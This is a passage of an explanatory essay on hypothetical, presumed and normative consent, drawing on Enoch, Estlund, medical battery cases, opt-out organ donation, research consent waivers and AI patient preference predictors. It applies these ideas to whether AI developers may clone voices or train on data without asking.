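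This leads him to distinguish nonalienation, living in keeping with one's own deep commitments, from sovereignty, having the final say. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy a concern for nonalienation, because a doctor who gives a patient the treatment her commitments would have led her to choose does not act against those commitments. It can't satisfy a concern for sovereignty. If someone is entitled to decide about the salt and has decided, what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. So Dworkin was right about sovereignty, and the people who thought the doctor could rely on the patient's hypothetical consent were right about nonalienation.

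The distinction also accounts for the judgements about the five patients:

| Patient | What a transfusion offends against | Enoch's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, would accept | Neither | Permissible |
| Unconscious, would refuse from fear | Neither, or not seriously | Permissible |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Nonalienation | Troubling, perhaps impermissible |
| Awake, refuses from fear | Sovereignty | Troubling, perhaps impermissible |
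| Awake Christian Scientist | Both | More troubling than the frightened patient who is awake |

Sex is the clearest case in which sovereignty dominates. Once a person has said no, her hypothetical consent cannot make it permissible to go ahead. Sovereignty matters almost as much in politics. A dictatorship that governed in perfect harmony with its subjects' deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, because they would have no say. Enoch therefore gives up one of the cases he began with and accepts that hypothetical consent cannot make a state's authority legitimate. He still counts it in a government's favour if its arrangements suit everyone's commitments. *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022) returns to the political side of the distinction.

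He says less about how sovereignty applies at the bridge, where the woman is awake and seems to have made a decision the bystander should respect. The most likely answer is that she decided to cross a sound bridge and hasn't yet decided whether to cross a dangerous one. If she heard the warning and still wanted to cross, the bystander would have a much weaker case for holding her back.

Respecting a person's sovereignty can itself require interpreting what they want. In an example Enoch credits to Peter Railton, a composer seems to have made a slip in her score, and a musician who corrects it may be respecting her authority over the piece. He can't claim that if she is there insisting that the note is right. Similarly, a sound engineer who removes a cough from a recording that a presenter has licensed may be respecting her authority over it, but it would be hard to describe a whole new script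 in her voice as a correction.

### The colleague's book

Japa Pallikkathayil gave an example that is directly relevant to the presenter. A man wants to borrow a book from the office of a colleague who is away. She would gladly agree if he asked, but she would resent his taking it without asking.

So she can object to what he did even if she would have said yes, because that yes depends on his asking, and he didn't ask. Enoch mentions the case only in a footnote, where he suggests that one might instead ask what an ideal adviser, looking after the colleague as she actually is, would want others to do. An adviser who knew that she minded unasked borrowing would presumably tell the borrower to wait. This repair seems to work, but it removes most of the convenience of hypothetical consent, because the borrower now has to know what she thinks about not being asked as well as about lending books.

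Her resentment may be reasonable. By asking, he would have treated the book as hers, and she could have told him to keep it away from his coffee or return it by Friday. For the same reason, even if a company proved beyond doubt that the presenter would have accepted its offer, she could reasonably object that it never asked her.

### Less ambitious uses of hypothetical consent

Hypothetical consent might matter without making anything permissible. Arthur Kuflik argued against Thomson that it can be morally relevant even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for any particular verdict. Enoch agrees and compares it to actual consent in boxing. People who think boxing is wrong will still think a punch is worse if the other person never agreed to fight. Similarly, the presenter's hypothetical consent could make the company's wrong less serious. Kuflik also connects hypothetical consent to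 autonomy, but Enoch objects that he never explains how acting on a decision a person didn't make could respect her authority to make it.

On Enoch's reading, Cynthia Stark gives hypothetical consent a different role. She thinks that what a person would have agreed to can affect that person's own reasons for acting, but doesn't directly change how others may treat them. A presenter who knows she would have taken the deal may therefore have some reason not to sue, but that would not mean the company had permission when it cloned her voice.

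### What a person ought to agree to

A company might instead claim that the presenter ought to have agreed, whatever she would have said. If the app served blind people for free and needed only an hour of old recordings, refusing might seem mean. The nearest philosophical model is "normative consent", which Estlund (2005) proposed as a basis for authority in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*. By "authority" he means the moral power to create duties by giving commands.

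In Estlund's example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant trying to help the injured orders a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe refuses. Estlund thinks Joe is wrong to refuse, and finds it implausible that he escapes her authority merely because he is despicable. Everyone accepts that consent can be void, for instance if someone extracts it by threats. Estlund asks why refusal should never be void, and suggests that when it is, the person is in the same moral position as if they had agreed. He extends this to people who never had an opportunity to agree, because if their refusal would have been void, they lose nothing that matters when nobody asks them.

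That last step would be very useful to a developer, but Estlund does not think that every wrongful refusal is void. A man may be wrong to refuse to lend his idle car to a friend who has often lent him hers, but she still may not take it. A wrongful refusal of sex still forbids sex. But a roommate who never lets anyone play the stereo eventually loses the power to object. Estlund admits he has no general criterion for when a refusal is void. He tentatively suggests that void refusals may be easier to accept where they do not permit anyone to interfere with another's person or property. Authority fits because it gives Joe a duty to obey without permitting anyone to do anything to him.

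The presenter's refusal to let the company clone her voice seems more like the car owner's refusal, which may be ungenerous but is still binding. A developer could say that cloning is like playing the stereo, since it leaves her throat and belongings untouched. That comparison is weak because the roommates share the room and each has some claim to decide what happens in it, whereas the company had no claim on the presenter's voice before it made the copy.

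Normative consent also faces a sharper form of the idleness objection. In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) reports Gopal Sreenivasan's argument that the facts that make it wrong to refuse authority could establish the authority directly. The injured passengers need help and the attendant knows what to do, so perhaps Joe must obey her for those reasons alone. Estlund replies that Sreenivasan has imagined a simpler theory but hasn't produced one. One could equally say that the facts behind a car sale might justify the buyer driving away without a contract, but nobody would accept this without hearing how. In *Normative Consent and Authority*, he adds that a duty to consent can help explain authority even though the duty has its own explanation. Enoch still thinks normative consent is especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument, because its hypothetical condition, that the person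 does what she ought to do, is itself moral.

Frank, in *Against Normative Consent*, presents a dilemma that is a stronger objection to the developer's argument. If a person already has a duty to do exactly what she would agree to, her agreement is unnecessary, just as nobody needs to consent to a rule against killing his neighbours. If her duty is less specific, she can choose how to fulfil it. Frank imagines neighbours who have each promised to lend out one garden tool a month. Each has a duty to consent to some loan, but no neighbour can demand the hedge trimmer, because its owner might prefer to lend something else. Likewise, even if the presenter had a duty to do something for blind listeners, a company would not be entitled to choose her contribution and take it, because she could record a novel herself or give money to a charity instead.

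### Whether sovereignty governs voices, faces and data

Enoch writes about transfusions, states and salt, so applying his distinction to AI goes beyond anything he claims. But the literature on consent does treat likeness as something a person can give or refuse. Simons quotes Heidi Hurd's well-known list of things that consent transforms, which includes consent turning the commercial appropriation of someone's name and likeness into a biography. This example doesn't settle which concern the person's consent serves.

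There is a reasonable argument that consent here mainly protects nonalienation. People who complain about a copy of their voice often complain about what it said. A vegetarian would hate to hear her voice advertising sausages but might not mind it reading out train times. If that is right, a developer who kept to uses that fitted her commitments would have given her most of what consent is for. The argument seems even stronger for training data, because hardly anyone has a deep commitment about whether a model learns from a film review they posted years ago. Enoch also says that his daughter should give way about the salt "at least after" he has asserted himself, and most people have never asserted anything about their voices.

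The same example supports the case for sovereignty, because the decision about salt was still his to make even though it was about as trivial as a decision can be. A developer therefore can't show that a person lacks sovereignty by showing that little is at stake for her values. Nor does her silence count for much if she didn't know there was anything to object to. Kirkpatrick's comparison with the forged cheque also gives a reason to think that the final say over imitation belongs to the person imitated.

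The difference between the presenter and the unconscious patient also favours sovereignty. Sovereignty is less of a concern in the emergency room because the patient can't decide anything and would die if doctors waited for her to wake. The person whose voice a company copies is usually awake, competent and reachable by email. Simons regards actual consent as the "gold standard" and would let people rely on predicted consent mainly where actual consent isn't feasible. Otherwise, he warns, doctors could treat patients based on what most patients like. He also quotes Joel Feinberg's conditions for relying on a person's mere disposition to consent, which are that the evidence is overwhelming, there is no time to ask, and the act prevents a serious loss rather than merely conferring a benefit. The app company had months to ask the presenter and wasn't preventing any loss.

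When a developer trains a model on millions of people's recordings, those people differ from the patient because they are all able to decide, even if asking them would be expensive. The developer will answer that it can't write to everyone, which may be true and may matter to what the law should require.

However, a person doesn't have sovereignty over all data that concerns her. A shop may remember what it sold her, and a biographer may write about a politician who objects. If training on a public film review falls outside the reviewer's sovereignty, the developer doesn't need her consent, so it doesn't need her hypothetical consent either. Nonalienation could still count against the training. A novelist who has spent her life opposing machine-written fiction has a complaint about training that the casual reviewer lacks, even if neither has a right to decide. Hypothetical refusals count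 as much as hypothetical consent, so developers who rely on what people would have agreed to should expect objections from people like her.

Small private uses are probably different. Tom Dougherty suggested to Enoch that a passenger may gently touch a sleeping stranger to wake him at the last stop, since he would surely agree. Simons describes a woman who tickles a close friend by surprise, which would be no fun if she had to ask first. Suppose a family clones a grandmother's voice to sing one verse at her birthday party. They know her well, she can stop it at once, and asking her that morning would spoil the surprise. It would be harsh to say they wronged her. But Simons notes that the woman could have asked long beforehand whether her friend minds tickling, and the family could ask the grandmother a similar question. A company that plans to sell the voice for years has neither excuse,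 because it has time to ask and no surprise to spoil.

Suppose, finally, that a developer always guessed right and used people only in ways that suited their deepest commitments. *How nudging upsets autonomy* uses the same distinction to explain what is wrong with nudging, which means steering people's choices through how their options are presented. It argues that even the best nudges break the link between the two values, so that a person's life may fit her commitments but not because she had the final say. A voice-cloning company that always guessed right would do something similar to the presenter. She would hear her voice reading only articles she admired, but the company would have chosen them.

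How badly the company treated her still depends on her own wishes and values. If she would have taken the job gladly and approves of everything the app reads out, the company only overrode her final say, as a doctor would by transfusing a frightened patient against his protests. If she despises half the publications, the company also used her voice for material that conflicts with her convictions, and she is closer to the Christian Scientist who is awake and refuses treatment.

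## Presumed consent in emergencies, organ donation and research

Some medical practices already proceed without the person's consent. Surgeons treat unconscious patients, many countries count people who have not objected as organ donors, and American researchers may sometimes enrol people in studies without asking them. An AI developer who wants to treat silence as consent could cite all three as precedents. How well each one supports the developer's case depends on who benefits, why nobody asks the person, and what happens if the person has refused.

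### Emergency treatment

In an emergency the patient herself benefits, and the doctor can't ask her because she is unconscious or too ill to answer. The Ontario Court of Appeal, in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), drew partly on a standard American textbook to explain when a doctor may go ahead:

- The patient cannot decide, and nobody with legal authority to decide for her is available.
- Waiting for consent would put her at risk of death or serious injury.
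- She needs the treatment to save her life or preserve her health.
- The doctor has no reason to believe she would refuse, so he may assume that she, like a reasonable person, would want help.

Courts often say that consent is "implied" in these cases, although an unconscious patient has done nothing to signal it. The Ontario judges thought it more accurate to say that necessity gives the doctor a privilege to act without consent. On that view, a developer can't cite emergency treatment to show that probable consent counts as consent. The patient's wishes still matter, because the doctor loses the privilege once they know that she refuses.

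Georgette Malette was unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash in 1979 when a nurse found a signed card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. Dr Shulman gave her transfusions anyway. He thought she might have left the faith since signing the card, or signed it under pressure, or might change her mind if she knew she was about to die. She recovered and sued him. The trial judge found that he had acted competently and may well have saved her life, but awarded her $20,000 for battery (unlawful touching). The appeal court agreed. Shulman could have proceeded if he had real evidence that the card did not express her wishes, but he was only speculating. Enoch is unsure whether a doctor may transfuse an unconscious believer, but the Ontario judges had no doubt that Shulman acted unlawfully, because Malette had refused in writing.

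Anna Mohr agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon examined her left ear, found it in a worse state and operated on that one instead, which she had neither agreed to nor refused. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that he had operated skilfully and the operation was generally beneficial, although she claimed that it had damaged her hearing.

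The surgeon argued that this was an emergency. The court agreed that a surgeon may deal with an unexpected danger to life or health found during an operation. But this surgeon had discovered the disease by examining the left ear separately, after deciding that the right one did not need the planned surgery, and it wasn't clear that the left ear needed treatment before she woke up. He also pointed out that a doctor present at her request had not objected. The court replied that this doctor had come to calm her fears, and that nothing showed he had authority to agree to a different operation.

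The surgeon's last argument was that he had been careful and had meant no harm. The court held that an operation without consent is a battery unless an emergency justifies it, however good the surgeon's intentions. His good faith and the benefit to the patient could affect only how much he owed her. The first jury had awarded $14,322.50, which the trial court set aside as excessive, and a second jury awarded $3,500. The trial court then ruled for the surgeon, finding that there had been an emergency after all, but the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed that ruling in its second *Mohr v. Williams* decision (1906). The judges wondered why, if the ear was so dangerous, he had done nothing for nearly three weeks after noticing an obstruction in it.

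If courts treated a cloned voice in the same way, the presenter's revived reputation would matter only when they decided how much the company owed her. (Publicity law has its own rules on damages.)

In a case from Alberta, a patient expressly refused a treatment that he needed. Hop Sang had injured his hand in a car accident and asked a surgeon named Mulloy to treat it but not to amputate. Quimbee's *Mulloy v. Hop Sang* adds that he wanted his own doctor in another city to see the hand, and that he repeated his refusal in the operating room. Mulloy answered that he would decide based on what he found once Hop Sang was under anaesthetic. Hop Sang, whose English was poor, said nothing and probably had not understood.

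Mulloy amputated the hand to prevent blood poisoning, and two other doctors agreed this was necessary. Mulloy later sued for his fee. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Mulloy v. Hop San*, the trial judge dismissed his claim and awarded Hop Sang $50 for trespass to the person, and the appeal court upheld the decision in 1935. Hop Sang could not recover his lost wages or the cost of an artificial hand, because the accident, not the operation, had caused those losses.

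The judge found that nobody could have saved the hand, so the fifty dollars was for taking the decision away from the patient. American courts have sometimes awarded more. *Surgeon's Liability for Operation Without the Patient's Consent*, a 1928 note in the Michigan Law Review, gives the general rule as substantial damages, even if the operation succeeded and greatly benefited the patient.

Few uses of a voice would nearly meet the conditions for emergency treatment. The bank that checks a suspicious call against a customer's old recordings comes closest. But on the reasoning in Malette's case, the bank would have no excuse if the customer had told its staff never to analyse her voice.

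### Opt-out organ donation and the argument from mistakes

Organ donation after death gives less support to the argument from benefit, because the benefit goes to the patients who receive the organs rather than to the donor. Nobody can ask the donor by then, although somebody could have asked her while she was alive. If she recorded a refusal or told her family she objected, doctors do not take her organs.

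Opt-in and opt-out countries differ less in practice than their laws suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation of Human Organs* (2011), nearly all countries forbid donation if either the dead person or the family refused. Nearly all also allow doctors to take organs from someone who never consented, as long as the family agrees or at least does not refuse. So opt-in countries also use the organs of people who never said whether they wanted to donate.

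Gill (2004), in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, argues for opt-out on the grounds that it does more to respect the wishes of the dead, whereas most defenders appeal to the lives that transplants save. As MacKay explains in *Opt-out and consent*, Gill distinguishes two ways of respecting a person's autonomy: not interfering with her body without her explicit permission, and treating her body as she wishes. Gill accepts the rule against interference for people who can make their own decisions, but thinks it makes no sense for the brain-dead, because somebody has to do something with their bodies whether or not they left instructions. He concludes that their wishes should be the guide and that, where nobody knows those wishes, a government should choose the policy that least often goes against them.

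Suppose 100 people die without recording a decision, 70 of them would have wanted to donate, and doctors follow the default without consulting families. Under opt-out, doctors wrongly take organs from the 30 who would have objected, whereas under opt-in they wrongly take none from the other 70. Gill regards these mistakes as equally bad, so he prefers opt-out, which results in 30 mistakes rather than 70.

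One reply is that taking organs by mistake is worse than leaving them by mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bioethicists Robert Veatch and Lainie Ross argue that a person's rights can forbid doctors to remove her organs but cannot oblige them to do so. If a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a wrongful failure to remove, the 30 wrongful removals under opt-out outweigh the 70 wrongful failures under opt-in, so opt-in is better. The two policies are equally bad when a wrongful removal is about 2.3 times as bad. But someone who takes rights seriously may refuse to weigh the two mistakes against each other at any ratio, because doctors violate the rights of 30 people under opt-out, while the 70 people under opt-in only miss out on something they wanted.

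Defenders of opt-out answer that doctors also treat unconscious patients, some of whom would have objected, and nobody wants emergency rooms to stop doing so. This comparison makes opt-out look better than it should, because an unconscious patient may die if doctors wrongly leave her untreated, whereas a dead woman who wanted to donate her kidneys but is buried with them loses only the fulfilment of that wish. If we consider only the dead person's interests, as Gill does, an unwanted removal seems a worse mistake than a missed donation, but nobody knows whether it is 2.3 times worse.

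The assumption that 70 of the 100 would donate is also shakier than it looks, because people who stay silent are not a random sample. Under opt-out, firm objectors register their refusal and leave the silent group, so the remaining people are more willing on average. Under opt-in, keen donors register and the remaining people are less willing. (Some of the silent may never have thought about donation, in which case neither policy can get their wishes wrong.)

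The Netherlands wrote to every adult when it introduced opt-out in 2020. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, report that by January 2026 the register listed 34% of adults as willing and 31% as unwilling. Another 11% had left the decision to a relative or someone else, and the 24% who did not respond were listed as having no objection. If those who did not respond are split in the same proportion as those who answered yes or no, about 52 in every 100 of them would want to donate. Opt-out would then lead to 48 mistakes and opt-in to 52, so anyone who thought taking organs from an unwilling person even a tenth worse than failing to take them from a willing one would have to prefer opt-in.

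MacKay objects that Gill asks what to do with a brain-dead body, whereas a donor register is for people who are alive and able to answer. This objection doesn't depend on numbers. MacKay imagines a surgeon whose patient may need blood during an operation. A fair number of people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses, and the surgeon doesn't know whether she is one. He ought to ask her beforehand, and her being unconscious when the question came up would be a poor excuse for not having asked. In MacKay's view, respect for autonomy requires asking in advance if there is a real chance the decision will arise, people are likely to care about it, and asking is not unreasonably burdensome.

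MacKay does not conclude that opt-out is wrong overall, since other considerations, such as saving people who will die without a transplant, may outweigh the failure to ask. An app company could cite only its subscribers' convenience. MacKay would also allow doctors to take organs without consent if the person can no longer give it but had clearly said she wanted to donate. A developer who knows only that most people would agree has no such statement from the person whose likeness or data it would use.

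The philosopher Ben Saunders goes further, arguing that silence under an opt-out law can be actual consent. If the chair of a meeting says that silence will count as agreement and nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. Saunders requires only that the government make the rule clear and that opting out be reasonably easy. MacKay replies that people must also understand the rule, and he cites a survey in which only 28% of Europeans knew their country's donation regulations. In Austria, which has an opt-out law, the figure was 19%. A developer who puts an opt-out switch on a settings page has the same problem if users don't know the switch exists.

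### Whether opt-out increases donation

Justifying opt-out by the lives it saves requires evidence that it saves lives. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found that opt-out countries had about six times the registration rate of opt-in countries. But opt-out systems count everyone who does nothing as registered, so a high registration rate is weak evidence of more transplants. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies over time. They concluded that donation and transplantation rates are also higher under opt-out, though the law is one of many influences.

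Countries with opt-out laws may also have better transplant services, so following a country through a change in its law is more informative than comparing countries with different laws. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, found no increase in the five countries they studied. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in, counting England, Scotland and Wales separately. On average, switching added 1.21 deceased donors per million people a year, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Argentina and Wales gained about five per million, while England lost about three.

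The same study found that switching to opt-out reduced the number of living donors by 4.59 per million, or 29%. Güntürkün and colleagues think this is because people believe the new law has solved the shortage. In their survey, Austrians, who live under opt-out, were less willing than Germans, who live under opt-in, to give an organ to a friend or a stranger, but just as willing to give one to close family.

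England and the Netherlands changed their laws during the pandemic, which makes their results harder to interpret. Jansen and colleagues report that the share of English families who agreed to donation fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, though a government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the law was unlikely to have caused this. In the Netherlands, the overall rate of consent did not change significantly, partly because asking everyone brought out many refusals that the old register did not contain. Among potential donors in Dutch intensive care units, the proportion registered as unwilling rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025.

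In both countries, fewer than half of families agreed to donation when the dead person's willingness was only presumed. Some families were probably following their own feelings, but they knew the person, and most were not prepared to treat silence as consent.

*Opt In?* (Chan, Gupta and Xu, 2026) may explain why the results are so mixed. Using data from 94 countries, it found that opt-out laws were associated with more donation only where officials enforced them strictly and families had little power to overrule presumed consent. Elsewhere the change was negligible or negative. If this is right, defenders of opt-out face a difficulty, because the policy helps recipients mainly in places where the people who knew the donor best can't correct a mistaken presumption. Donation rates also depend heavily on things other than the law. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current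 Consent Systems* notes that Spain has consistently had much higher donation rates than England, although their legal frameworks are similar.

### Research without consent

Medical research mostly benefits future patients, and researchers normally need consent from the people they study. In the United States, an institutional review board, a committee that must approve such research in advance, can make exceptions.

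Suppose researchers want to compare two treatments for cardiac arrest. Patients collapse without warning and need help within minutes, so researchers can't ask for their consent at the time or identify them in advance to ask earlier. *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (21 CFR 50.24) allows a review board to approve such a study without requiring every patient's consent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, called this a "narrow exception" when it introduced the rule in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996).

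The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Taking part must offer them a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal studies and other earlier research, and the risks must be reasonable given their condition. A particular patient may still not benefit, since the rule permits trials in which some patients receive a placebo. The board must also find that researchers could not practicably do the study if they needed everyone's consent.

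Even then, while there is still time to treat the patient, researchers must try to reach someone with legal authority to decide for her and, if feasible, ask that person for consent. If no such person is available, they must try to reach another relative and ask whether he or she objects. Before the study begins, the communities from which the patients will come must be consulted and the plans must be made public. The patient must be told as early as feasible that she is in the study and may leave it without penalty. If she is still incapacitated, her representative or a relative must be told instead. The prospect of benefit is only one of the requirements, and meeting it does not excuse researchers from the others.

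A separate federal rule lets a board waive consent for research, but only if the research poses minimal risk, as Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* explains. The rule is section 46.116 of title 45, part of a policy called the Common Rule. An example of such research is a study that searches 20,000 old hospital records for a drug's side effects. Many of the people in the records have moved or died, and future patients get almost all of the benefit. Since January 2024 the FDA has also allowed waivers for some minimal-risk trials.

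The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) sets further conditions for a waiver under the Common Rule. The study must not be practicable without the waiver or, if it uses identifiable data or samples, without those. Where appropriate, the researchers must give people more information afterwards. If someone has already refused a general request to store her identifiable data and use it in later research, the board can't waive the need for her consent.

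The waiver must also not adversely affect people's "rights and welfare". Benefit concerns only welfare, so a researcher who proved that everyone in the records would be better off would still have to satisfy the board that the waiver would not adversely affect their rights.

A developer who trains a speech model on old recordings could say, like the researchers with the hospital records, that contacting everyone is impractical. But researchers have to persuade a board to waive the consent requirement, whereas a developer may be the only judge of whether its use is harmless.

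### Comparing the cost of asking with the cost of guessing

A simple calculation shows how expensive asking would have to be before presuming consent became the cheaper policy. Let *p* be the chance that a person would agree, *h* the loss from using someone who is unwilling, and *c* the cost of asking. Someone who presumes consent uses everybody, with an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*h* per person. Someone who asks pays *c* each time but uses only the willing. Asking is therefore better when

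*c* < (1 − *p*)*h*

Suppose 90% of people would agree, using an unwilling person does 100 units of harm, and asking someone imposes a burden equivalent to 2 units of harm. Presuming consent then does 10 units of harm per person on average, so asking is better even though the presumption would be right nine times out of ten. Presuming would be better only if more than 98% of people were willing or the burden of asking were more than 10 units. A larger number of people doesn't by itself change the result, because asking a million people would impose a burden of 2 million units, while presuming their consent would do 10 million units of harm.

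Other invented figures give different answers:

| Situation | *p* | *h* | *c* | Expected loss from presuming | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A voice clone whose owner is easy to reach | 0.9 | 100 | 2 | 10 | Asking |
| The same clone, if the company thinks 99% would agree | 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 1 | Presuming |
| A trivial use | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Presuming |
| An unconscious patient who would die waiting | 0.9 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | Presuming |

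A company that wants to use someone's voice will get the answer it prefers if it overestimates the owner's willingness by only nine percentage points. This is a good reason not to let the company make the estimate.

The calculation assumes that everyone replies. Suppose half of the willing people never open the letter, and each of them misses a benefit worth 20 units. The loss from asking rises to 2 + (0.9 × 0.5 × 20) = 11 units, and presuming consent becomes slightly better than asking. This is probably the best argument for opt-out rules, and people make it about organ donors who never get round to registering. But it depends on the benefit being real and fairly large for the people who would have agreed.

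A further assumption is that willing people lose nothing when nobody asks them. Some do lose something, like a colleague who would gladly lend her book but resents finding it gone. If each willing person loses 5 units by not being asked, presuming consent adds another 4.5 units of loss per person.

The calculation also adds together losses that fall on different people. The company pays for asking, but the unwilling person suffers if it doesn't ask. If only one in ten unwilling people gets full compensation, the company pays an average of 1 unit per person for presuming consent and 2 for asking. It therefore saves money by not asking, even though the total loss is five times what it would be if it asked.

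Someone who believes in sovereignty, in Enoch's sense of having the final say, would object to the method itself. She thinks asking does more than reveal whether a person belongs to the willing 90%, because the person's answer is what gives permission. She would want the company to ask even if *p* were exactly 1, although the expected loss from presuming consent would then be zero and, by this calculation, asking would never be worthwhile, however easy it was.

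Making *h* enormous would not capture this view. Even the slightest chance of refusal would then rule out presuming consent, and a doctor would have to let an unconscious patient die because the patient might be one of the few who refuse blood. Defenders of sovereignty need not accept that. They object that any figure for *h* is somebody else's estimate of what a person's decision is worth, when the decision was that person's to make.

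Judges are more willing to weigh a refusal against other interests. The Ontario court gave Malette the "final say" about her treatment, but it also wrote that her interest in refusing outweighed the state's interest in preserving life. It would not, however, let the doctor override her refusal on the ground that the transfusion was good for her.

A defender of sovereignty may accept that people need make only reasonable efforts to ask, so the difficulty of asking can still matter to her. But if those efforts fail, she would not usually conclude that they may go ahead, because they can normally leave the other person alone. If the app company had been unable to find the presenter's address, it could have hired someone else to do the voice. A doctor in an emergency has no such alternative, because the patient might die without treatment.

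## Whether an AI prediction of a person's choice can count as consent

A company that presumes consent from silence uses the likeness or data of people who would refuse as well as those who would agree. A model that could tell the two groups apart would remove much of that problem. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, medical ethicists first suggested such a model in 2007, for patients who can no longer decide for themselves.

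### How the predictors would work

When a patient loses the capacity to decide and has left no clear instructions, doctors usually ask a surrogate, typically a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. Relatives often don't know, and many find the responsibility distressing. In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed helping surrogates with a statistical "patient preference predictor".

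Researchers would survey a representative sample of adults. Each person would answer 110 to 130 questions about their circumstances and values, their general goals for care, and the treatment they would want in various situations. A situation might specify how badly their mind was impaired, how burdensome the treatment would be and what condition it would probably leave them in. The researchers would then work out which characteristics go with which choices.

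Suppose a 57-year-old woman with a college education is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. Her doctor would enter her age, education and other characteristics into a predictive model, which would return the treatment she most likely prefers, based on the preferences of similar people. Her relatives and doctors would still decide, and they would consult the model only if they knew neither what she wanted nor which treatment was medically best for her.

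Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that such decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or income. Earp and colleagues designed their personalised predictor to meet this objection. They would fine-tune an existing language model (train it further) on material by or about one patient. This could include her emails, blog posts, health records and questionnaire answers, and perhaps her purchases and browsing history. Relatives could fill gaps by answering questions about her.

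Someone would then describe the medical situation and ask the model what the patient would want. It might predict that a young woman would want tube feeding to continue, even though most women her age would not. It would also estimate how certain she was and how she would want others to make the decision, for instance how much say to give her family. Where the law gives relatives authority, they would decide what to do with the prediction.

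*Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no patient preference predictor of either design was in clinical use 18 years after the original proposal.

### How often relatives guess right

A predictor can make mistakes and still be more accurate than relatives. The usual baseline for relatives' accuracy is a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that the review combined 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates considered hypothetical scenarios, mostly about life-saving treatment. The patients said what they would want, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates were right 68% of the time overall, 79% when the scenario involved the patient's current health and 58%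 when it involved dementia. A single informal conversation about the patient's wishes did not improve their accuracy.

A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

Even these modest figures can overstate how well surrogates predict a person's choices. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 people whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Their surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly, but 97.5% of the people wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have done better. The researchers also asked whether people would join a standard clinical trial, which is closer to consenting to data use. Surrogates were right 74% of the time, while always guessing no would have been right 78.5% of the time.

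### Tests of models on individual people

So far, models have predicted people's medical choices about as well as relatives have, or somewhat better. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Their three models, which used conventional machine learning rather than a language model, were right up to 70.6% of the time, and all were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

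Language models have produced similar figures. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted about 70% of patients' choices from samples of their other answers. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a later paper by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports 80% after the model was shown five earlier choices. However, the 605 patients in that test were synthetic, generated from a statistical model of real patients' answers. Because their choices followed a formula, they were probably easier to predict than those of real patients.

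The personalised predictor is at an early stage. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project reports 86.7% agreement between participants and a prototype. This is promising, but it would be weaker evidence if participants saw the system's suggestion before deciding.

The most detailed evidence on named individuals comes from outside medicine. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, who each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and completed surveys. In the current version of the study, the researchers gave this material to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and had it answer questions about politics, religion, family and similar subjects as each person would. They withheld that person's own answers to those questions.

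| Method of prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same people answering again two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given both the interview and the surveys, the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's answers as well as they match their own. But when people played economic games for real money, the model predicted their choices no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Agreeing to license one's voice for a fee may be more like those games than like an opinion survey.

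Supporters of the personalised predictor sometimes overstate such results. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* cites an earlier version of the study for "about 85%" accuracy and suggests that a similar figure in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, whereas the 68% for surrogates is the share of predictions that were correct. Based on the figures in the table, always guessing the most common answer would score about 75% when divided by the same rate.

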